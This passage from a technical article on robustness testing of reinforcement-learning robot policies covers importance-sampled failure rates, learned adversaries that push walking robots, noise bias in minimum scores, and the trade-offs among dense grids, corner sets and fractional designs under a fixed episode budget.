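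failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ wₜ·Cₜ, with wₜ = ρ(θₜ) / q(θₜ).

A condition that the search draws a hundred times as often as ρ would gets a weight of 1/100. If f(θ) is the probability of failure at θ, the expected value of one term is

∫ q(θ) · [ρ(θ)/q(θ)] · f(θ) dθ = ∫ ρ(θ)·f(θ) dθ,

which is the true failure rate under ρ. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It works only if q can produce every condition that has a chance both of occurring under ρ and of causing a failure.

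For example, suppose a policy with three uncertain parameters fails in a region near one corner that holds 0.1% of the box. A tester takes half the draws uniformly from the whole box and half from the failing region. Out of 100 runs, about 50 fail. Each failure has a weight of 1/500.5, so the estimated failure rate is 50/(100 × 500.5), or 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. Plain random sampling would need about 100,000 runs for the same precision.

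This tester already knew where the failures were. Suppose a second failing region elsewhere fills 1% of the box, making the true rate 1.1%. Only the uniform half of the draws can reach it, and there is a 61% chance that all 100 draws miss it. The estimate then stays at about 0.1%, roughly one eleventh of the true rate, and nothing in the results indicates a problem. The method is still correct on average because an occasional hit, with a weight of 2, pushes the estimate far too high. If the tester had drawn only from the first region, the estimate would stay at 0.1% however many runs followed.

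Uesato and colleagues show that the best q is proportional to ρ(θ)·√f(θ). A condition that causes a failure in one run out of 100 should therefore be sampled a tenth as often as an equally likely condition that always causes one. Since f is unknown, they use the predictor in its place. They draw a condition from ρ and run it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. They then compute the weights from the predictor's values.

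This method needed 750 episodes for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000. These savings, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover all kinds of failure. The researchers checked the results against random tests of 5 million and 20 million episodes.

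Better estimates also help with choosing a policy. Of 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training, 36 had no failures in the random test, so their results couldn't be used to rank them. The version chosen using the directed test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using the random test.

Corner sets and most optimizer runs can't provide such estimates. The corners have zero probability under a continuous distribution, so no weights can turn results at 256 corners into a failure rate for the box. In a genetic algorithm, each new condition depends on earlier results in a complicated way, and the tester usually doesn't know q. Even with known weights, the failure rate applies only to the chosen ρ.

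### An adversary for a walking robot

All these searches choose conditions before an episode starts. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to disturb a four-legged robot while it walked. This adversary observes the robot's state and chooses new disturbances at every time step, so the test uses the dynamic model rather than the parameter box, where θ is constant. With six disturbances every 0.02 seconds, the adversary chooses 300 values for each second of walking, which makes testing every corner infeasible.

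In a simple case, the adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 N forward or backward and up to 100 N sideways. The researchers compared it with four standard tests: a constant random push, random pushes at regular intervals, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot fall every time. The results are compatible because the harmful sequences are too rare among random ones to have turned up. A thousand random trials without a fall show, with 95% confidence, only that such pushes cause falls in less than 0.3% of cases.

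People also struggled to find these sequences. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to knock over the simulated robot using joysticks, which also let them override some of its steering commands. Three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary with similar limits on observation and reaction speed took 1.38 seconds.

The second policy was much harder to defeat. It had controlled robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in caves and tunnels. The adversary could make small changes to the steering commands, the robot's estimate of its own orientation (by up to 3°), and the forces on its feet (by up to 15 N). The adversary never caused a fall by changing just one of these, but it did when it changed any two or all three. A tester who varied only one kind of disturbance at a time would have concluded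 that the policy was safe within these limits.

The adversary's reward also mattered. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the robot's return, it learned to make the robot walk badly and wear out its motors, but not to make it fall. It learned to do that only when they penalized it for every step that the robot stayed up. They also rewarded it for tilting or shaking the body and for overloading the joints. Training worked without these two extra rewards, but took about three times as long. They had to penalize abrupt changes too, because otherwise the adversary kept switching between its most extreme values, which real sensor errors don't do.

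The researchers repeated the attack on the real robot, using only the steering commands and orientation errors. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance when the errors could reach 3° but stayed up when they were limited to 2°. During ordinary indoor walking, its orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3°. The weakness was therefore real, although ordinary errors would rarely follow the harmful pattern by chance.

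*Keep on Going* (2025) adapts this approach to humanoid robots. Its adversary disturbs both the sensor readings and the motor commands, but only at a few time steps, on the reasoning that disturbances at other times have little effect on a humanoid.

### Checking a failure

A failure found by search proves that the policy can fail under that condition, but the condition may not be the cause. The robot described earlier, for example, falls in one of every 20 episodes whatever the floor or load. A search that runs it once under each of 1,000 conditions will find about 50 failures, none of them caused by mass or friction. If the tester runs each of these failing conditions twice more and keeps only those where the robot falls all three times, the chance that any remain is about one in eight.

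*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) uses such repetitions. One agent proposes changes that might make a robot policy fail, and another improves the policy. If the policy appears to fail, the system runs the same case twice more before counting it as a loss. For changes that happen during a run, the policy must also succeed in every case without the change, so a failure with the change is good evidence that the change caused it.

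Some conditions are too hard for any policy. Suppose a car is 50 m behind another and closing at 20 m/s. It has to slow down at 4 m/s² to avoid a crash, so if ice limits its braking to 2 m/s², every policy will crash. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar car-following example to show how such conditions can mislead training. If the policy always trains on the worst parameters, and no policy can succeed under them, it learns nothing about the easier cases. The paper's method therefore learns which parameters are feasible while it trains the policy.

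The same problem affects tests in very large boxes, such as the one in which an Ant's leg weighs 30 times as much as its torso. One way to check whether a failing condition is solvable is to train a new policy on that condition alone. If the new policy succeeds, the original has a weakness that training could in principle remove. If the new policy also fails, the condition may be impossible, or the training may have gone wrong.

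### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence than a found failure, because another search might have succeeded. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared a full grid of adversary settings with random selections of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. No random selection produced a stronger attack than the grid, but larger selections came closer. A tester who tried only a few settings would thus have reported a higher worst-case return for the same policy.

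The range of conditions searched matters as much as the length of the search. In one experiment with the simple walking policy, Shi and colleagues let the adversary push the robot to one side only, then trained the policy further against these pushes. A new adversary trained to push to both sides made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes in the direction that the first adversary couldn't use.

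They also retrained the competition policy, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, although the same kind of attack had worked at 3° before the retraining. The policy's walking accuracy hardly changed. But each training run of the adversary usually settles on a single strategy, so a different reward or starting point might still reveal another weakness.

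If 299 random runs produce no failure, the tester can state with a given confidence that the share of failing conditions is below some limit, whatever the shape of the failing region. A directed search that finds no failure in 299 runs supports such a statement only if the tester knows q and the weights are small enough. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both kinds of test in parallel when estimating a failure rate. The tester uses the random test's estimate if that test finds several failures, and the directed test's estimate otherwise. This takes at most twice as many runs as the random test alone.

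## Cost, noise and reuse: dense validation grids against small corner sets

A tester who fixes the conditions in advance, instead of searching for them, can calculate how many episodes the test needs before running it. The table is based on ten values per parameter and 30 episodes per condition, the numbers Tanabe and colleagues used for M2TD3.

| Parameters | Grid conditions | Grid episodes | Corners | Corner episodes |
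| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 3,000 | 4 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 100 million | 3 billion | 256 | 7,680 |

A simulator that runs 100 episodes per second would finish the three-parameter grid in five minutes, a five-parameter grid in about eight hours, and an eight-parameter grid in 347 days. It would finish all 256 corners of the eight-parameter grid in 77 seconds.

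In *Quantification before Selection*, Xu, Ma and Li (2022) tested walking robots at ten values per parameter, from 0.2 to 2.0 times the default, with 20 episodes per condition. They ran the full grid for two parameters. For seven, the full grid would have had ten million conditions, so they drew 1,000 at random. If they drew uniformly from the full ranges, the chance that at least one draw fell in the top or bottom 5% of the range for all seven parameters was about 1 in 10,000. Testing all 128 corners as well would have added 13% more conditions.

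Varying one factor at a time also takes little compute. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared 20 training methods under 220 perturbations, each of a single type, such as a change in friction or a delay in the motor commands. With 20 episodes and five training seeds, that is up to 22,000 episodes per method. When they retested two of the strongest methods under several perturbations combined, scores dropped more than under any one of those perturbations alone, and both methods fell below half of their normal score.

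Even a few hundred conditions are too many to test on a real robot. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot arm that has to handle an object at any of 121 positions on a table with three possible heights. Testing all 363 combinations 30 times each, at two minutes per trial, would take 363 hours. The paper's method instead chooses each trial based on the results so far. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, also consider how much effort a trial takes, since changing the task may mean rearranging objects or switching robots. Both methods aim to estimate performance across all conditions, so they don't concentrate on the worst one.

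Another way to save computation is to repeat each test fewer times. Yonezawa and colleagues ran each trained policy once at each corner, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran each point of the J-turn grid once. One run is enough if the simulator gives the same result every time. Otherwise, the lowest result may be low only by chance.

### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a policy has an expected return of exactly 3,000 under every condition, and single episodes have a standard deviation of 500. An average over 30 episodes then has a standard error of 500/√30, or 91. Some averages land above 3,000 and some below, and the minimum picks out the lowest. With roughly normal noise, the tester will on average report these figures:

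| Conditions tested | Reported minimum | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2,906 | −94 |
| 8 | 2,870 | −130 |
| 100 | 2,771 | −229 |
| 256 | 2,742 | −258 |
| 1,000 | 2,704 | −296 |

The policy is the same in every row, so minimum scores from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. A dense grid makes any policy look worse than a corner set does, even if no condition is harder.

When the true returns differ between conditions, the reported minimum is still too low on average, or at best correct. Let k be the condition in the test set with the lowest true return. The reported minimum can't be higher than the estimate at k, which is correct on average. Statisticians call the opposite bias the winner's curse, where the best of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), that bias is especially strong when many candidates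 are close to the top. In a robustness test, the downward bias is strongest for a policy that does about equally well in every condition.

This can reverse a ranking. For example, a rival to the policy above might score 3,200 at 99 grid points and 2,800 at the last one. The first policy's true worst case is 200 points better, but its reported minimum averages 2,771, while the rival's averages about 2,798. The rival has only one low-scoring condition, and noise is as likely to raise that score as to lower it. A tester who picks the policy with the higher reported minimum will therefore usually pick the one with the worse true minimum.

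A tail average is less biased than the minimum. With 100 equal conditions, the mean of the lowest ten is about 160 points too low, compared with 229 for the minimum. The mean over all conditions has no such bias. Running more episodes also helps, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, so cutting it from 229 points to 23 takes 3,000 episodes per condition instead of 30.

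Rerunning only the condition that scored lowest takes much less computation. The tester runs it for, say, 300 new episodes with fresh seeds (the numbers that start the simulator's random generator) and reports the average of the new episodes alone. The chance variation that lowered the first result does not affect the new episodes, so their average is an unbiased estimate for that condition. Pooling old and new episodes would bring back part of the error, about 21 points in the 100-condition example. The rerun can still be slightly off as an estimate of the true minimum, because the tester may have picked the wrong condition, and then the new average is too high. On average, the true minimum of the test set therefore lies between the first figure and the second, and reporting both shows how much noise there was.

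Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) run all tests in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* with one fixed seed. This makes every result repeatable, but each condition passes or fails on a single draw of the noise.

### Choosing a policy and judging it

A dense grid is most useful during development. It shows where the return starts to fall and whether it falls gradually or suddenly, which helps a developer choose between policies or widen the training ranges. It also shows which parameters matter. Xu and colleagues found that the HalfCheetah's return did not decline when they changed the mass of its shins or the friction of its feet over the full range from 0.2 to 2.0 times the default. Dropping a parameter halves the number of corners, but a parameter that has no effect by itself may still matter when another one is extreme.

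A grid's scores become less trustworthy the more often a developer uses them to choose between policies. Suppose 50 policies are equally good and the developer keeps the one with the highest mean. With 30 episodes per condition, the winner's score is about 21 points too high on a grid of 100 conditions and about 103 points too high on four corners. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which traces this effect to work by Smith and Winkler in 2006, separates finding the best option from estimating its value. Picking the highest scorer can be sensible even though its score is inflated.

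The error on the grid is smaller because of its 3,000 episodes, not its 100 conditions, so four corners with 750 episodes each would do equally well. Extra episodes don't help if the winning policy really is better at those four corners and worse elsewhere. Detecting that specialization requires new conditions, because new seeds only correct for luck. Usaratniwart and colleagues reuse 25 validation conditions in every round of their GERS method but draw new seeds each time. They acknowledge that some of the method's gain may come from picking the best of many policies.

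A tester can easily get new conditions by drawing another random sample or shifting a grid by half a step, but a parameter box has only one set of corners. Suppose a policy fails with a heavy torso on slick ground, and the developer retrains it with more heavy robots and slippery floors. If the policy then passes at that corner, the repair worked there, but the tester can no longer use that result to predict how the policy will handle difficulties that nobody has looked for.

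This is a strong reason to save the corners for one final test. They take only minutes to run, and they lie far from the conditions used during development. Xu and colleagues set their ranges similarly, with 0.8 to 1.2 times the default for training, 0.5 to 1.5 for choosing the best version of each policy, and 0.2 to 2.0 for the test. Five of their ten test values fall inside the range they used for choosing, but the two limits are well outside it.

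If the policy fails the final test, the developer will want to fix it and test again. With eight parameters, the developer can prepare for this by splitting the 256 corners into two halves, according to whether an even or odd number of parameters are at their upper limit. One half can guide development while the other stays unused. The separation is imperfect, because each corner in one half has eight neighbors in the other that differ from it in a single parameter.

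### Impossible corners and arbitrary limits

Corner sets combine extreme values as if the parameters were independent, so they may include combinations that no real machine has. If a manufacturer builds the Walker in several sizes, the larger ones have both heavier torsos and heavier thighs. When each mass varies by 50% in either direction, one corner pairs a 1.77 kg torso with a 5.90 kg thigh, about three times the normal thigh-to-torso mass ratio. Failing at that corner would not be a reason to reject the policy for these machines.

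Changing the parameters solves this. Let s be the robot's overall size factor, from 0.5 to 1.5, and let r describe how far the thigh departs from the normal proportions, from 0.9 to 1.1. The torso mass is then 3.53·s and the thigh mass 3.93·s·r. The four corners in s and r are:

- torso 1.77 kg, thigh 1.77 kg
- torso 1.77 kg, thigh 2.16 kg
- torso 5.30 kg, thigh 5.31 kg
- torso 5.30 kg, thigh 6.48 kg

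All four are plausible robots. The tester needs to know how strongly the masses are related, and measuring a few dozen robots would give a fair estimate. Without these measurements, an implausible corner is still worth running because a pass there is encouraging, although a failure is hard to interpret.

The parameter limits are often guesses. Grids and uniform samples also depend on them, but the uncertainty affects corner sets most because changing the limits moves every corner. Even a single limit can greatly change the result. For example, the Hopper's worst score fell sharply when its friction range was widened.

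A tester can respond by testing the corners of several nested boxes. With three parameters, corners at a quarter, half and the full distance from the nominal values to the extremes make 24 conditions. The results show how far from the nominal values a policy starts to fail, as the ring scores do for the Go2.

### Tests that every policy fails

If all policies score zero at a corner, testing there doesn't help choose between them. Even when scores stay above zero, differences shrink as conditions get harder. In the RobustRLlib comparison, methods designed for robustness led standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels and by 5.1 points at the most severe.

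*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect for robot arms that follow written instructions using camera images. One experiment shifted the camera either before or partway through a run. At full strength, a policy called X-VLA succeeded in 1.3% of runs with the early shift and 12.4% with the late one. That difference of 11 percentage points grew to 22 at half strength. The full-strength test understated how much timing mattered because the success rate with the early shift was already close to zero.

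A tester can therefore move the limits inward until at least some policies pass, or replace pass and fail with a graded score, such as the time before the robot falls. The tester also needs to know whether the condition can be solved at all. Lin and colleagues count a test as valid only if some sequence of actions would pass it, and they provide separately trained policies to confirm that the failures in three of their tasks were avoidable. Zhang and colleagues check every scene for collisions, visibility and reach before running any policy, though they note that these checks don't prove the task is still possible.

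A test that every policy fails can still be a good test. If the machine will operate under the test conditions, the result means that none of the policies is ready, and an easier set that ranks them clearly would hide this.

### When two values stand for a whole range

A corner set represents each parameter by two values, so the result may depend heavily on which two. LIBERO-MAX measures something close to this dependence. Its 8,000 test cases cover eight kinds of disturbance, including moving the target, shifting the camera and adding noise to the images. Each kind has two fixed versions that differ in direction, size or placement, with 500 cases per version.

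Zhang and colleagues tested 14 policies under two versions of each disturbance. The largest difference in success rate between versions for each policy ranged from 12.2 to 36.4 percentage points. For the policy π0.5, success rates under the two versions of the camera shift differed by 35.6 points. Testing only one version could have made π0.5 look either fairly robust to camera shifts or very sensitive to them.

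As Zhang and colleagues point out, the two versions use different tasks and starting scenes, so the camera setting may not explain the whole difference. Each figure is also the largest of eight, which exaggerates it, but with 500 cases per version, chance alone would make the largest difference only about 6 points. The disturbances occur during a run, whereas mass and friction stay constant in a corner test, so the exact numbers don't apply to corner tests.

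A small test set can estimate average performance quite reliably. LIBERO-MAX has a reduced version with 800 randomly chosen cases, a tenth of the total, which keeps the same mix of disturbances. Every policy's success rate on the reduced version was within 2.4 points of its full result, and 88 of the 91 pairs of policies kept their order. The other three pairs were at most 2.3 points apart on the full set. This worked because the cases were selected randomly across all the disturbances. A corner set can't estimate the average in the same way, because its few conditions are chosen for being extreme.

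### Fractions of the corners

With many parameters, even the corners become expensive, but a well-chosen fraction can cover most combinations. Write +1 for an upper limit and −1 for a lower one. With three parameters, keep only the corners where the product of the three signs is +1:

- (+1, +1, +1)
- (+1, −1, −1)
- (−1, +1, −1)
- (−1, −1, +1)

These four corners still include all four combinations of limits for any two of the three parameters. A policy that fails whenever the torso is heavy and the ground is slick, regardless of the third parameter, will fail at one of them.

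For eight parameters, 16 of the 256 corners can cover every combination of limits for any three parameters. The tester codes each lower limit as −1 and each upper limit as +1, runs parameters a, b, c and d through all 16 combinations, and sets the other four to the products abc, abd, acd and bcd. At 30 episodes per corner, this takes 480 episodes instead of 7,680. A failure that needs all eight parameters at particular limits occurs at only one corner, and the set has a 1 in 16 chance of including it.

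The drivetrain results suggest that testing such a fraction of the corners could work well for that system, since switching two of the damping values barely changed the model-based controller's error. But a fraction should not be the final test for a system whose worst corner could depend on many parameters at once.

### Samples that spread out

Space-filling designs avoid the clusters and gaps of a random sample. The best-known is the Latin hypercube, in which a tester with 100 runs divides each parameter's range into 100 slices and places exactly one run in each slice. When there are many parameters, however, its runs rarely come near a corner, as with a random sample.

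Lin and colleagues developed a method that places each new test where existing ones are sparsest. On a line from 0 to 1 with tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test goes at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbor, and the one after at 0.5. With several parameters, the method chooses one value at a time. Early tests therefore tend to lie on the boundary, and later ones fill the interior.

They varied the starting state in four simulated tasks and counted the tests needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

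| Task | Edges first | Random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole | 63 | 492 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 70 | 533 |
| Walking humanoid | 525 | 1,261 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 444 | 2,177 |

The humanoid's starting state has 47 dimensions and more than 100 trillion corners, too many to test in full. The hill task is the exception to starting at the edges, because its hardest start is in the middle of the range, at the bottom of the valley with no speed. Lin and colleagues adjusted the method to begin there. Their savings therefore depend partly on knowing in advance where a task is hard, which a tester may not know for mass and friction.

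### Three thousand episodes for three parameters

Suppose a tester has 3,000 episodes to judge one finished policy with three uncertain parameters. The policy's return is 3,000 almost everywhere, with the same spread of 500 as before, but falls to 2,000 when all three parameters are in the outer tenth of their ranges at one particular corner. The simplest plans spend the whole budget on one set:

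| Test set | Conditions | Episodes each | Standard error | Error of the minimum if all conditions are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-level grid | 1,000 | 3 | 289 | −936 |
| Five-level grid | 125 | 24 | 102 | −264 |
| Corners | 8 | 375 | 26 | −37 |

The ten-level grid includes the bad corner but runs it only three times. The lowest of the 999 healthy conditions will average about 2,064 by chance, so the real failure is hardly distinguishable from noise. The corner set finds it beyond any doubt, but uses far more episodes than it needs and tests nothing inside the box. A mixed plan spreads the budget:

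| Step | Conditions | Episodes each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All corners | 8 | 60 | 480 |
| Center of the box and nominal values | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Random conditions | 300 | 5 | 1,500 |
| Rerun of the lowest corner | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Rerun of the ten lowest random conditions | 10 | 60 | 600 |

With 60 episodes, a corner's average return has a standard error of 65, so a drop of 1,000 is unmistakable. Testing the center gives an early warning if the return dips in the middle of the box. By the sample-size rule, the 300 random conditions have a 95% chance of including at least one from any given region that fills 1% of the box. With five episodes per condition, a drop of 1,000 would almost certainly put a condition among the ten lowest. A drop of 300 would do so less than a third of the time, so this plan can miss moderate weaknesses inside the box. The random conditions also provide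 an estimate of average performance.

The five-level grid is a strong alternative when there are only three parameters. It includes the corners, and at 12 episodes per condition it would leave half the budget for reruns. Its weakness is its regular spacing. If the policy fails whenever friction is between 27% and 47% of the way up its range, it fails in a fifth of the parameter space, but the grid misses all of these failures because its nearest friction values are at 25% and 50%. About 60 of the 300 random conditions would fall in that band. With eight parameters, the five-level grid is impractical because it would have 390,625 conditions.

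If the same budget also has to cover choosing between five candidate policies, the tester could run all five under the same 100 random conditions, with five episodes per policy in each condition, for a total of 2,500 episodes. That leaves enough to test the chosen policy at all eight corners with 60 episodes each. This plan works only if nobody has looked at results from the corners before.
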